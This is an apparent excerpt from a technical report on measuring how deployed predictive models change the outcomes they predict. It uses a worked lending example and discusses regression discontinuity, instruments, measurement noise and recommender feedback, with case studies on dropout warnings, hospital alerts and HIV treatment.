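The simplified formula requires neighbours' predictions to match a person's own exactly, including under the new model. If they differ by up to δ, the formula can be wrong by up to βδ, so a gap of five points could cause an error of up to one point of default. Adding independent noise to each prediction also breaks this requirement, because it gives neighbours different scores. A regression on such data would return about 0.5. To estimate the total effect with noise, the lender would have to give everyone in a neighbourhood the same random adjustment.

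Spillovers can also work against the direct effect, as when a school district runs short of money for extra help. Proposition 7 excludes this case, in which an experiment on a few students would greatly overstate what a new model could achieve.

### Methods that learn from successive deployments

Most research on performative prediction aims to find a good model rather than measure the effect of predictions, but many of its methods compare deployments in the same way. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe one family of these methods, explored in 2021 by Izzo and colleagues and by Miller and colleagues. The learner deploys slightly different models, observes how the loss changes, and adjusts the model in the direction that reduces it.

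Suppose the lender uses ŷ = kx and wants accurate predictions. With k = 1, applicants with x = 10 get a score of 10 and default at a rate of 15, a squared error of 25. With k = 1.1, their score is 11 and their default rate is 15.5, so the squared error drops to 20.25 and the lender raises k further. The lender can also estimate the effect of the prediction from these two deployments, since a one-point higher score came with a half-point higher default rate. A lender that wanted fewer defaults would lower k instead.

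Small steps of this kind can get stuck. They reliably find the best model only if the loss, plotted against the model's parameters, forms a single bowl, and feedback can destroy that shape even for a simple loss. Miller and colleagues also proposed learning how deployment changes the data and then calculating the best model directly. They assumed that the data shift in proportion to the model's parameters, while Izzo and colleagues assumed a mixture of bell curves whose centres depend on the deployed model. If the effect is linear, the lender could calculate k = 2 directly from its two deployments, but any error in the estimated effect would grow with the distance from the deployed models.

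Jagadeesan and colleagues (2022) found a way to rule out some models without deploying them. After each deployment, the lender can use the full set of new records to calculate how well any other model would have predicted those outcomes. That model's performance would differ once deployed, because deploying it would change the outcomes, but a limit on the strength of the feedback also limits the difference. Suppose the lender knows that changing a prediction by one point never moves the default rate by more than 0.6 points. At x = 10, the deployed model, 2x, correctly predicts a default rate of 20. The candidate ŷ = x would predict 10, so deploying it would move the rate by at most six points, to between 14 and 26. Its prediction would be at least four points too low, and a lender interested only in accuracy could reject it in favour of 2x.

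One model's records cannot supply the limit of 0.6, so it has to come from another source. The search can also be very long. Jagadeesan and colleagues evaluate a search by its regret, the total extra loss from deploying models other than the best one. When feedback is present, their upper bound on the average regret per deployment shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(d+2)) once T, the number of deployments, is large. Here d is a measure of the problem's complexity that is at most the number of model parameters. Halving the bound takes eight times as many deployments if d is 1, and 4,096 times as many if d is 10. Few lenders could try even eight models, because each set of loans takes so long to mature.

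### Confidence intervals when a model keeps retraining

Sampling error also causes a problem when each model is trained on data that the previous model influenced. If chance makes the first model's predictions of default risk slightly too high, the next borrowers pay more interest and default more often. Part of the error then carries over to the second model, and standard confidence intervals do not account for this.

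Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, proved that the estimated parameters are still approximately normally distributed after any fixed number of rounds, and they derived the variance. For a model with one parameter, it follows the rule

next variance = s² × current variance + new sampling variance

Here s is the change in the retrained model when the deployed model changes by one unit. If the lender deploys ŷ = kx, the default rate is (1 + 0.5k)x, so the retrained model has the slope 1 + 0.5k and s is 0.5. In this example s is the effect of the prediction itself. If each round adds the same amount of sampling variance, the total settles at 1/(1 − 0.25), or 1.33 times the amount from one round. An interval that ignored the inherited part and aimed for 95% coverage would contain the true value only about 91% of the time. (Coverage here has its usual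 statistical meaning for intervals, the share that contain the true value.)

The lender therefore needs s to calculate a correct interval, but generally cannot estimate it from the records of one deterministic model. Li and colleagues estimate s by also deploying slightly altered versions of the model, one for each parameter, and suggest using different prices in different local markets. Small alterations, like small amounts of noise, disturb customers less than large ones but require more data. They also approximate a curved response more accurately.

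In simulations with 1,000 trials, Li and colleagues' intervals came close to 90% coverage as the samples grew. This was a weak test of inherited error, because the feedback in the simulation was only about 0.02. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in a longer paper from November 2026 that extends this work, ran harder tests with 10,000 repetitions each. The table below gives the share of intervals or regions, all aiming for 95%, that contained the stable model:

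| Experiment | Feedback (s) | One round of training | Retraining, inherited error ignored | Retraining, inherited error included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, mild feedback | 0.008 | 82.0% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Lending, strong feedback | 0.57 | 4.4% | 92.1% | 96.6% |
| Support for students | 0.13 | 80.4% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| Choosing a language model's answering mode | 0.07 | 84.9% | 98.6% | 98.6% |

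Training once fails because it estimates the best model for data from the first deployment, not the stable model. Under strong feedback, its intervals contained the model it estimates 95% of the time but the stable model only 4% of the time. Retraining fixes most of this. Some of the other figures exceed 95% because Gao and colleagues widen their intervals to allow for the remaining distance to the stable model. Without that widening, intervals that ignored inherited error contained the current round's target only 88.8% of the time under strong feedback, compared with 94.7% for the full method.

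Inherited error made little difference in the other three experiments because the variance depends on the square of s. When s is 0.13, inherited error adds less than 2% to the variance. A lender could ignore this error once it has established that its feedback is weak.

The lending experiments differ from the lending example in this report's earlier calculations because the model changes who applies, not a given borrower's chance of default. High interest rates drive away safer borrowers. The student experiment is closer to outcome performativity, because students whom the model predicts are less likely to succeed are more likely to get support, which changes their results. Gao and colleagues based this experiment on data from a real study but used a neural network to generate the students' results. In the last experiment, a router chooses between a language model's fast and slow modes and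 learns from whichever mode gave the best of five answers, so its choices shape its training data.

None of these experiments compared models that an organisation had deployed on real people. In their February 2026 survey, Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no dataset built by deploying several models in the real world and recording the data each produced. They explain that such a dataset would be expensive and sometimes unethical to collect, and would cover only the models someone had tried. They also worry that it would be tied to one type of model, because the usual theory lets the data depend on a model's internal parameters. That problem disappears under outcome performativity, where two models that make the same prediction have the same effect. A lender could then use records from two old scoring formulas to evaluate a neural network, if it had stored the scores.

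## Using cutoffs in the score

Random scores and second models both have drawbacks, and many organisations use neither. But many turn a score into a label, such as "high risk", before anyone acts on it. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), such thresholds are pervasive, and their placement may depend on a limited budget or on how harmful false positives are relative to false negatives. Nearly identical people on either side of a cutoff get different labels, so comparing their outcomes can reveal the label's effect even if a single deterministic model issued every label.

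The method is called regression discontinuity, and Thistlethwaite and Campbell published it in 1960. For example, laboratories flag a blood test for prostate cancer as abnormal when the result is above a cutoff. *Abnormal Flagging of Prostate Specific Antigen Screening Tests* uses this cutoff to study whether the flag itself leads to more follow-up tests. Men just above and just below the cutoff have practically the same risk of cancer, so a sudden difference in follow-up there must come from the flag.

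### Reading the effect from a jump

Suppose the lender's model still computes a score of 2x, but the lender now issues only two predictions. Applicants with scores below 40 get a prediction of 20, labelled "low risk", and the rest get 60, labelled "high risk". The cutoff is at a baseline risk of x = 20. The true default rate is still x + 0.5ŷ, which is x + 10 below the cutoff and x + 30 above it.

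Just below x = 20 the default rate is almost 30%, and at x = 20 it is 50%. Baseline risk hardly differs between these applicants, so the label must have caused the 20-point jump. The two predictions differ by 40 points, so the default rate rises by 0.5 points per predicted point.

Strictly speaking, the records still lack coverage, because all applicants with the same x get the same label. The rival rule from the proof of Proposition 3, which attributes all defaults to x and none to the label, also still fits the records. But under that rule, baseline risk alone would have to make the default rate jump by 20 points exactly at the lender's cutoff. The analyst excludes this rule by assuming that the features affect the outcome smoothly.

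The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the score that determines the label, and a window around the cutoff, such as scores from 30 to 50.
2. Fit a straight line to the outcomes on each side of the cutoff, using only cases in the window.
3. Measure the gap between the two lines at the cutoff.
4. Check whether anyone manipulated the scores, and whether anything else changes at the same cutoff.

One regression can carry out the second and third steps together:

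Y = α + τL + γ(s − c) + β(s − c)L + error

Here s is the score, c is the cutoff, and L is 1 for cases with the high-risk label and 0 for the others. The lines have slopes γ and γ + β, and τ is the jump.

Fitting lines corrects for differences in baseline risk between applicants on the two sides of the cutoff, who are only roughly alike. If applicants are spread evenly between scores of 30 and 50, the average default rate is 27.5% below the cutoff and 52.5% above it. Baseline risk accounts for five points of that 25-point difference, and fitting lines removes them. If the true relation between score and default is curved, some error remains, and it shrinks with the square of the window's width.

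A narrow window therefore reduces bias but leaves fewer cases. To estimate the effect per predicted point with a standard error of 0.05, the lender needs about 9,000 loans with scores between 30 and 50, which means about 45,000 loans in total if scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If it had assigned the two labels at random within that window, a quarter of the 9,000 would have been enough. Owen and Varian found the same factor of four when they compared a strict cutoff with full randomization.

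### Checking the cutoff

Suppose loan officers know the cutoff and re-enter the incomes of applicants they trust until a score of 41 becomes 39. The applicants left just above the cutoff are then riskier than their scores suggest, and the jump overstates the effect of the label. This would probably show up in a histogram of scores as too many applicants just below 40 and too few just above it.

Analysts can also check whether other characteristics, such as age or years in the current job, jump at the cutoff. These characteristics should not jump, because the label cannot change them, but one that was not recorded still could. The protocol for a study of a Brazilian pension, *Impact of a non-contributory pension for older adults on hospitalisations and mortality*, includes both checks but notes that the underlying assumption cannot be tested directly.

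The protocol also requires that no other action starts at the same cutoff. Suppose the lender's insurer demands a guarantor for every loan with a score of 40 or more. The jump then combines the effects of the label and the guarantor. If the lender later moved its cutoff to 50, the insurer's rule would stay at 40, and the change in defaults would differ from the forecast. But if loan officers ask for a guarantor because they see the label, the guarantor is part of the label's effect, so the estimate should include it.

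### From one cutoff to every applicant

The jump gives the effect at the cutoff, but a candidate model may relabel applicants far from it. Proposition 6 in Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' paper states when the data identify the effect everywhere. It requires that the features vary continuously, that the model issues at least two distinct predictions, and that the average outcome is a sum:

M(x, ŷ) = g₁(x) + g₂(ŷ)

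The function g₁ is the direct effect of the features and must be smooth. Because the effects are added, changing the label shifts the expected outcome by the same amount for everyone.

The proof relies on the prediction being constant between cutoffs. Among applicants with the same prediction, the slope of the default rate in x therefore reflects only the direct effect of the features. The analyst can measure this slope on both sides of a cutoff and use it to estimate one applicant's outcome from another's, adjusting for their difference in x.

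No applicants with x = 30 received the low-risk label, but the lender can calculate what their default rate would have been under it. Applicants with x = 10 did receive that label, and they default at a rate of 20. The direct slope is 1 everywhere, so moving from x = 10 to x = 30 adds 20 points, for a rate of 40. Applicants with x = 30 actually default at a rate of 60, and the high-risk label accounts for the other 20 points.

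This argument works only for predictions that the model has issued, because it needs a starting point with the right label. Applying it to a candidate model that issued a third prediction, 40, would require a further assumption, such as a linear effect. The argument also needs applicants at every baseline risk along the way. If nobody had a baseline risk between 15 and 25, the lender could not tell how much of the rise in defaults across that gap came from the features.

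### When the effect fades away from the cutoff

If the effects of the features and the label add, the two fitted lines should have the same slope at the cutoff. Different slopes would be evidence against additivity, but equal slopes would not prove it.

Suppose the high-risk label raises default rates by 20 points for applicants with baseline risks up to 30, but the effect then falls steadily to zero at 40. The riskiest borrowers might have so many other debts that a cheaper loan would not keep them from defaulting. Suppose also that default rates under the labels the lender issued are the same as before, x + 10 below the cutoff and x + 30 above it. The records would then be identical to those in the additive case, with the same jump and slopes.

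Now the lender considers moving the cutoff from a score of 40 to 90, which would give the low-risk label to everyone with a baseline risk between 20 and 45. If it assumed additivity, it would expect default to fall by 20 points for all of them, but the true average reduction would be 12 points. At x = 40, the lender would expect the default rate to fall from 70 to 50, but it would actually stay at 70.

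The lender could safely make a small change. If it moved the cutoff only to 44, it would relabel applicants with baseline risks between 20 and 22, and their default rate would fall by 20 points as expected. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend such local updates, exploring gradually instead of switching abruptly to a very different model. After each move, the lender could measure the jump again. It would still find 20 points with the cutoff at 60 but only 10 at 70, so it would know that the effect was fading.

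### Simulations with rounded predictions

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the idea in their Census simulation by rounding the deployed model's income predictions to four values. They then trained a linear outcome model on the features and the rounded prediction, using all the data instead of a window around each cutoff, and without measuring individual jumps. This outcome model forecast outcomes under the new model about as well as a forecaster trained on data from the new model's deployment.

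The same outcome model had failed with unrounded predictions, so rounding fixed the problem. But all the assumptions held here, because the true outcome was a linear sum of features and prediction, and the outcome model had exactly that form.

In a harder test, the deployed and new models made yes-or-no predictions, and the outcome equalled the prediction with probability p and the person's original outcome otherwise. The researchers used data on income, travel time and credit, and the outcome model did not have the correct form. Including the prediction still improved accuracy for almost all values of p. When p was very small, it slightly reduced accuracy in some cases, probably because the deployed model's predictions were correlated with the outcome anyway and the outcome model treated this correlation as an effect of the prediction.

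The average outcome in this simulation was p times the prediction plus (1 − p) times a function of the features. Because these terms are added, a given change in the prediction has the same effect on everyone. The simulation therefore does not test effects that differ between people, such as the fading effect described above. It does show that the approach can tolerate a wrong guess about the shape of the features' effect.

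### The Wisconsin dropout warnings

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. At the start of each school year, the system estimates every public middle school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. It uses more than 40 features, including test scores, attendance, family income and the make-up of the school. School staff can look up the results online, and counsellors use them mainly to decide which new ninth-graders need attention first.

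In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied about 215,000 students from four cohorts who had received scores in eighth grade and whose graduation outcomes were known.

The system takes each student's predicted chance and puts a margin of error on either side, which is about three percentage points for nearly all students. It labels students high-risk if this whole range is below a threshold of 78.5%, low-risk if the whole range is above it, and moderate-risk otherwise. In practice, the cutoffs are therefore at predicted chances of about 75.5% and 81.5%. About 11% of students are labelled high-risk and 6% moderate-risk. The department advises schools to act on high-risk students first.

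Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and just under 70% of high-risk students. The gap of 27 percentage points between the low-risk and high-risk groups does not measure the label's effect, because the system gives the high-risk label to students who were already less likely to graduate. The label is meant to bring these students help, but reading the gap as an effect would imply that it lowers their chance of graduating on time.

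To separate the two, Perdomo and colleagues compared students within one percentage point of each cutoff, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year. The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 points compared with the moderate one (95% interval: −2 to 11.6), and the moderate label raised it by an estimated 2.2 points compared with the low-risk one (95% interval: −2.7 to 7.1). Both estimates have the opposite sign from the raw comparison, but both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect.

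The cutoff passed the usual checks. Scores did not bunch on either side, and students just above and below had similar attendance, family income and rates of disability. Perdomo and colleagues also repeated the analysis with other windows. For the high-risk label, they found:

| Distance from the cutoff | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% interval | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 points | +5.7 points | −4 to 15.5 | 952 |
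| Up to 1 point | +4.8 points | −2 to 11.6 | 1,888 |
| Up to 2 points | +2.4 points | −2.5 to 7.3 | 3,461 |

They describe their conclusions as insensitive to the window. This holds for the main conclusion, since every interval includes zero, but doubling the window halves the estimate, so the figure of about five points depends on the window chosen. Subgroup results were also uncertain. The estimate for girls was almost exactly zero, with an interval of ten points in each direction.

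The study started with 215,000 students, but fewer than 1% of them were close enough to the high-risk cutoff to be included in the comparison. The interval implies a standard error of about 3.5 points. With that precision, a study would have only about a 30% chance of finding a statistically significant result if the true effect were five points. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 7,000 students near the cutoff. There were 1,888 in four cohorts, so at that rate the state would need about 15 cohorts.

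The design also measures only what changes at the cutoff. Staff could see each student's score as well as the label. If a counsellor relied on the score, students with predicted chances of 75% and 76% would get similar help, so their graduation rates would be similar even if the help worked. The estimate also does not apply to a student with a predicted chance of 30%, who may need a different kind of help.

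Perdomo and colleagues therefore ran a second test that did not depend on the cutoff. They trained one model to predict graduation from the features alone and another from the features plus the system's scores and labels. The two were about equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.862 and 0.863. The department retrains its model every year, so similar students in different years could get different scores, and the test relied on this variation. The researchers acknowledge that the variation may have been too small to reveal an effect.

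An effect may be small because schools lacked the guidance and resources to turn a warning into useful help. Perdomo and colleagues also describe a randomized trial of early warning systems in 73 Midwestern schools. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly, but the trial found no effect on suspensions or low grades.

### Hospital alerts and warning emails

Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) found a clearer effect in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, which examined hospital alerts based on a commercial score that predicts whether a patient's condition will worsen. They used records of 9,938 patients at one academic hospital in 2021 and 2022. At the cutoff, the intervention was associated with a 10.4 percentage point drop in the share of patients who needed a rapid response team, moved to intensive care or suffered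 cardiac arrest. Patients' measured characteristics did not jump at the cutoff.

In a summary for hospital doctors, Hakimzada notes that deaths did not fall. The alert also started a joint procedure for nurses and doctors, so the study measured their combined effect, and a hospital that bought only the software might not get the same result. The outcome also needs some caution because staff decide when to call a rapid response team. If the alert brought a doctor to the bedside earlier, staff may have had less reason to make the formal call, whether or not the patient was better off.

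In *Effects of Early Warning Emails on Student Performance*, Massing, Reckmann and colleagues (2021) studied an introductory statistics course at a German university. They emailed a warning to students whose predicted chance of passing the final exam was low. The estimated effect was positive but imprecise. A single course has few students near any cutoff, and an email is a weaker intervention than a visit from a doctor.

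### Rules with many inputs and cutoffs

Some models have no single score on which to base a window. A simple decision tree, for example, may divide applicants into three groups and give everyone in a group the same score. Nobody then has a score close to the cutoff, but some applicants' incomes or debts may be close to the values at which the tree would have put them in another group.

Narita and Yata (2021), in *Algorithm is Experiment*, developed a method for such cases. It requires only that the analyst can run the rule on invented inputs. For the effect of a label, it works as follows:

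1. Rescale the inputs so that each has the same spread, and choose a small radius.
2. For each real applicant, generate many imaginary applicants at random within that radius, and calculate the share who would get the high-risk label.
3. Discard applicants for whom the share is 0 or 1, because everyone near them gets the same label.
4. Among the rest, regress the outcome on the label and the share.

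Narita and Yata call the limit of this share, as the radius shrinks to zero, the approximate propensity score. Suppose a lender labels applicants high-risk if their debts are above one limit and their time in their current job is below another. For an applicant exactly at the debt limit who has just started a job, half of the imaginary neighbours get the label, so the share is 0.5. For an applicant exactly at both limits, it is 0.25. The analyst does not have to locate the boundary, which would be very hard for a model with a hundred inputs.

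Narita and Yata prove that the effect at a point is identifiable only if the share there is strictly between 0 and 1, and that this condition is sufficient if average outcomes vary smoothly near the boundary. Almost every rule has some points that meet the condition. Their regression estimates an average effect for the people along the boundary.

They tested the method on 1,000 simulated samples, each with 10,000 people and 100 features. In each sample, a company assigned recommendations at random to 1% of the people and used a deterministic machine learning model for the rest. For several choices of radius, adding people near the model's boundary gave more accurate estimates than using the random 1% alone. A larger radius reduced the random error but increased the bias, as a wider window does.

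They then applied the method to $10 billion of US relief funding for hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic. A hospital qualified if it met three conditions: at least 20.2% on a measure of its share of low-income patients, at least $25,000 of unpaid care per bed, and a profit margin of 3% or less. In the raw data, each extra million dollars of funding was associated with 5.58 more beds occupied by COVID-19 patients. Among hospitals near the eligibility boundary, the estimated effect was close to zero or negative. The raw figure mostly reflected differences between hospitals that qualified and those that did not, as the raw graduation rates did in Wisconsin.

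A rule with separate limits can cover a wider range of cases than a cutoff in one score. A hospital with a profit margin near 3% is near the boundary whether it has just over $25,000 of unpaid care per bed or several times as much. But a hospital that easily meets all three conditions, and so probably needs the money most, is still far from the boundary.

*Breaking Ties* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Angrist and colleagues, 2021) extended the design to New York City's high schools, where many schools rank applicants by their own criteria and others use a lottery. Each selective school has its own cutoff, so the study combined comparisons at many cutoffs with the lottery's random assignments. Attending a school that the city had graded A raised maths scores modestly and may have raised graduation rates a little, but these effects were much smaller than a simple comparison with students at other schools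 suggested. The simple comparison overstated the effects of selective schools especially, because those schools choose students who would have done well elsewhere.

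## Using inputs that move the prediction but not the outcome

Even a deterministic model can give two equally risky applicants different scores if they differ only in an input that has nothing to do with default. Economists call such an input an instrument. The lender can use it much as it would use random noise added deliberately to the scores, but it has to argue that the input is unrelated to default, whereas random noise is unrelated by design.

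### An irrelevant input in the lending score

Suppose the lender gets its credit files from two bureaus, and a quirk in the file format adds ten points to the score for files from one of them. Call this input z, which is 10 for files from that bureau and 0 for the rest. The deployed model is ŷ = 2x + z. Applicants with x = 10 now receive a score of 20 or 30, and they default at a rate of 20 or 25, respectively. The ten-point difference in score raises the default rate by five points, so the effect is 0.5 per point of score.

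The algebra is the same as for deliberate noise, with z in place of the random part. The slope of the default rate on z is the effect b, which is 0.5, so a is again 2 − 2b = 1. Evaluating the candidate ŷ = x still requires assuming that the effect is linear, because nobody with x = 10 received a score of 10.

The calculation is valid only if z affects default through the score alone and shares no hidden cause with default. Suppose the bureau with the quirk mainly serves regions with high unemployment, so its applicants default two points more often at any given x and score. The default rates at x = 10 become 20 and 27, and the lender estimates an effect of 0.7. The lender then calculates a as 2 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.6 and forecasts a default rate of 13 for the candidate at x = 10 and z = 0, but the true rate is 15.

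No one can detect this mistake from the loan records. If z has its own coefficient c, the observed default rate is (a + 2b)x + (b + c)z, and its two slopes are not enough to determine a, b and c. Only outside knowledge, such as how the bureaus divide up their customers, can justify setting c to zero.

The error equals the hidden difference in default divided by the difference in score. If z moves the score by ten points, a hidden difference of 0.2 points raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.52. If z moves the score by one point, the same hidden difference raises the estimate to 0.7, so an input with little weight in the model is a risky choice.

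Retraining tends to remove good instruments. Under ŷ = 2x + z, the default rate is 2x + 0.5z, so a model refitted to these loans gives z half its former weight. Each later refit halves the weight again, so after five refits the ten-point difference has shrunk to 0.3 points. An input that adds 0.2 points of default per unit instead settles at a weight of 0.4. If an input has kept a substantial weight through many rounds of retraining, the lender should suspect that it is related to default.

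### Measurement noise

Retraining cannot remove measurement error in this way, because the model receives the useful information and the error as a single number. A test score, for example, reflects both ability and luck. Two equally able students may land on opposite sides of a cutoff because one guessed two more answers correctly. If those guesses affect the students' later results only through the label they receive, the labels are as good as randomly assigned.

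If an audit later gave the lender its applicants' exact baseline risks, it could calculate each error and use it as z. Usually, though, nobody knows the true values, and people with higher readings have higher true values on average. *Noise-Induced Randomization in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Eckles, Ignatiadis and colleagues, 2020) develops a correction for treatments that start at a cutoff. The analyst has to know how the errors are distributed, but not any individual's true value.

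A small version of the lending example shows how the correction works. Half of the applicants have a baseline risk of 10 and half have 30, but the lender sees only a rating from 1 to 4, which is often wrong:

| | Rating 1 | Rating 2 | Rating 3 | Rating 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of this rating if x = 10 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Chance of this rating if x = 30 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Label and prediction | Low risk, 20 | Low risk, 20 | High risk, 60 | High risk, 60 |
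| Observed default rate | 24 | 28 | 52 | 56 |

The high-risk label actually raises the default rate by 20 points, since the predictions differ by 40. Comparing all applicants with each label gives 54 − 26 = 28 points. Comparing only ratings 2 and 3 gives 24, which is still too high because rating 3 contains more of the risky applicants.

We now give applicants with ratings 2 and 3 a weight of 3, and those with ratings 1 and 4 a weight of −1. Applicants with x = 10 then contribute an average weight of 3 × 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.5 each to the low-risk group and 3 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.5 each to the high-risk group. Both averages are also 0.5 for x = 30, so the two weighted groups contain the same mix of applicants. Their default rates are (3 × 28 − 24)/2 = 30 percent and (3 × 52 − 56)/2 = 50 percent, which differ by the correct 20 points.

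These weights depend only on the error rates in the first two rows, so they would work equally well if nine in ten applicants had a baseline risk of 10, or if baseline risk affected default in some other way. With real data, exact balance may be impossible or require extreme weights. Eckles and colleagues therefore choose weights that limit both the remaining imbalance and the random error, and they widen the confidence interval to allow for the worst bias consistent with the observed readings.

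Analysts can estimate the errors by measuring the same people twice, since two readings of an unchanged quantity differ only by error. If they are unsure how much noise there is, a low guess is safer. Eckles and colleagues prove that understating the noise leaves the method valid, though less precise, because the analyst can treat the leftover noise as part of the true value. This guarantee doesn't cover overstating the noise, since the analyst would then mistake real differences between people for luck.

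The method's main application uses data on 11,306 South African patients with HIV. Guidelines at the time called for immediate treatment if a patient's CD4 count, a measure of immune function, was below 350. Repeated measurements of 553 other people showed a typical error of about 20% of the count. The method estimated that eligibility for immediate treatment raised the share of patients still in care a year later by 11.1 percentage points, plus or minus 10.2. A standard cutoff analysis gave an estimate of 17.0 points, plus or minus 7.6.

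The standard analysis is more precise because it assumes that outcomes vary smoothly with the count and estimates from the data how smoothly. Measurement error alone guarantees some smoothness, but much less. When the researchers ran a second cutoff method with only the guaranteed amount, the estimate was 7.1, plus or minus 13.0. Using the noise directly therefore gave a more precise estimate under the same assumption. In simulations with 10,000 people, it also gave shorter intervals than the standard analysis when scores came from tests with 25 to 100 questions. With 200 questions, luck affected scores less and the advantage disappeared.

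Noise also provides some information about people away from the cutoff, where the usual design has to extrapolate. Eckles and colleagues took the test scores of 18,174 children and created an artificial treatment with a large effect on average students and almost none on the strongest and weakest. Their intervals contained the true effects away from the cutoff but widened with distance from it, because noise rarely changes a score by much.

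A lender using this method would face several obstacles. The method handles a yes-or-no label, so a score that can take any value would need an extension. Some inputs, such as a home address, have no meaningful measurement error. An error in a credit file may also reach other banks, which then raise their own interest rates. The error would then affect default through those banks' loans too, and the lender would attribute the whole effect to its own score.

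### A platform's own past recommendations

Some systems base each new output partly on their previous one. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, use this memory as the instrument. They consider an outside auditor who wants to know how a video platform's recommendations affect what people watch, but cannot make the platform run an experiment. Their model has two equations:

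consumption = f(last consumption) + g(last recommendation) + shock

recommendation = h(current consumption) + r(last recommendation)

The shock stands for outside events, such as news or a new trend, and is independent from one period to the next. The auditor wants to know g, the effect of recommendations. Current consumption affects both the next recommendation and future consumption, so the auditor has to compare users with the same current consumption.

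Suppose that f keeps half of last week's viewing, each recommended video adds 0.2 hours, and the platform recommends one video per hour watched plus half of last week's number. Anna and Ben both watch ten hours of cooking videos this week, but they arrived there differently:

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Hours last week | 6 | 10 |
| Videos recommended last week | 8 | 12 |
| Hours expected this week | 4.6 | 7.4 |
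| Shock this week | +5.4 | +2.6 |
| Hours this week | 10 | 10 |
| Videos recommended this week | 14 | 16 |
| Hours expected next week | 7.8 | 8.2 |

Ben and Anna watched the same amount, but Ben gets two more recommendations and then watches 0.4 hours more than Anna. Dividing 0.4 by 2 gives the correct effect of 0.2 hours per recommendation.

The comparison needs shocks in two successive weeks. A shock last week made the users' viewing differ, so the platform gave them different recommendations. This week's shocks then brought them to the same ten hours of viewing. Without this week's shocks, users with the same current viewing would also have had the same viewing last week, and would have received the same recommendations.

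The platform's memory is just as important. If it recommended one video per hour watched and ignored its past output, Anna and Ben would both get ten recommendations, and the auditor would be back with a deterministic model and no coverage. Cheng and colleagues give an example of an ad system in which this depends on a single setting. The system updates its model after each period, and the number of ads it serves is

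(1 − k) × last number + k × current clicks

where k depends on the size of the update. At k = 1 the system forgets its past, and at k = 0 it stops responding to clicks. The auditor can use its records only at other values.

Control engineers knew a version of this idea. In the heated room described earlier, they could identify the heater's effect from the records when the regulator responded to an older temperature that no longer affected the room directly. A lender could produce similar data by limiting how fast a repeat customer's score can change. Two customers with the same features today could then have different scores because their previous scores differed. However, the features would have to capture every effect the previous scores had on the customers, including any debts left by an expensive loan.

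### The two theorems

Cheng and colleagues' first theorem allows f and g to have any shape. It states that the effect of any change in recommendations is identifiable if shocks occur in each of the two preceding periods and the platform is responsive. A platform is responsive if changes in a user's past consumption can move the remembered part of the current recommendation to any value. The auditor then needs only current consumption, the current recommendation and the next period's consumption.

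With fewer than two shocks, the effect can be unidentifiable. The proof is that subtracting an arbitrary function from the effect of recommendations and adding the matching amount to the effect of past consumption leaves the records unchanged. This is also why the lender's four rules fitted the same loans.

The theorem also requires that shocks can push consumption to any level. Real viewing hours cannot be negative or exceed the length of a week, so shocks will produce only some of the possible recommendations. We can learn little from Anna and Ben's records about what would happen if the platform recommended 100 cooking videos.

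The second theorem assumes that all four functions are linear, and then a single shock is enough if the auditor observes a longer stretch of time. Suppose a user starts from zero and a shock in week 1 leads to ten hours of viewing. With the same numbers as before and no further shocks, the records are:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours watched | 10 | 7 | 5.9 |
| Videos recommended | 10 | 12 | |

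Let a be the share of viewing that carries over and b the effect of one recommendation. The change from week 1 to week 2 gives 7 = 10a + 10b, and the next change gives 5.9 = 7a + 12b. The only solution is a = 0.5 and b = 0.2. If the platform ignored earlier weeks, it would recommend seven videos in week 2, and the user would watch 4.9 hours in week 3. The second equation would then be 4.9 = 7a + 7b, which is the first multiplied by 0.7, so the two equations would not determine a and b.

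With many video categories, the general condition is that past consumption can shift the remembered part of the recommendations in every direction. Cheng and colleagues prove that longer records make this condition easier to meet.

### Estimating the effect from records

Cheng and colleagues propose two estimators. One, the adjustment formula, groups records by current consumption. Within each group, it averages the next period's consumption among users who received a given recommendation, then combines these averages, weighted by group size. If nobody in a group received that recommendation, the formula cannot be computed.

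The other estimator uses regressions and is designed for linear systems. It first learns to forecast recommendations and later consumption from consumption alone, then subtracts those forecasts from the actual values. In the three-week example, the week 1 data imply one recommendation per hour watched and a fall in viewing to 70% by the following week. The forecast from seven hours in week 2 is therefore seven recommendations and 4.9 hours of viewing in week 3. The platform recommended five more videos than forecast, and the user watched one hour more, so the effect is 1/5 = 0.2 hours per video. For a system that starts from zero, Cheng and colleagues prove that the average squared error shrinks in proportion to the number of records. Like ordinary least squares, this estimator can return a number even when the records do not identify the effect.

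The researchers tested the adjustment formula in a simulator with 2,000 users and 1,000 items on four topics. Users gave an item an extra point if one of their last three recommendations had been on the same topic. The researchers estimated the average rating one user would give if the system recommended a certain topic. For a recommender that kept learning from ratings, the true value was about 4.76, and the paper reports the estimate as 4.68 in one place and 4.74 in another. These estimates held only one past rating fixed. Holding three fixed, to match the users' memory, left 4 of 27 combinations without data, so the formula gave no estimate.

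The result is encouraging, but it covers only one user and one topic. With two past ratings, there was often too little data to estimate the effects of the other three topics. An auditor would also have needed those estimates to tell whether one topic led to higher ratings than another.

The researchers also applied their approach to avocado prices and sales in two US regions from 2015 to 2018, treating price as the recommendation. Holding one past sales level fixed, they estimated that a high price reduced sales by about 15% compared with a low one. When they held nine past levels fixed, 73 of the 145 observed histories had no case with a high price, which shows how quickly coverage disappears as the history grows. These data cannot confirm the 15% estimate because the true effect is unknown. The estimate would be too large if shops cut prices before holidays, when people buy more avocados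 anyway.

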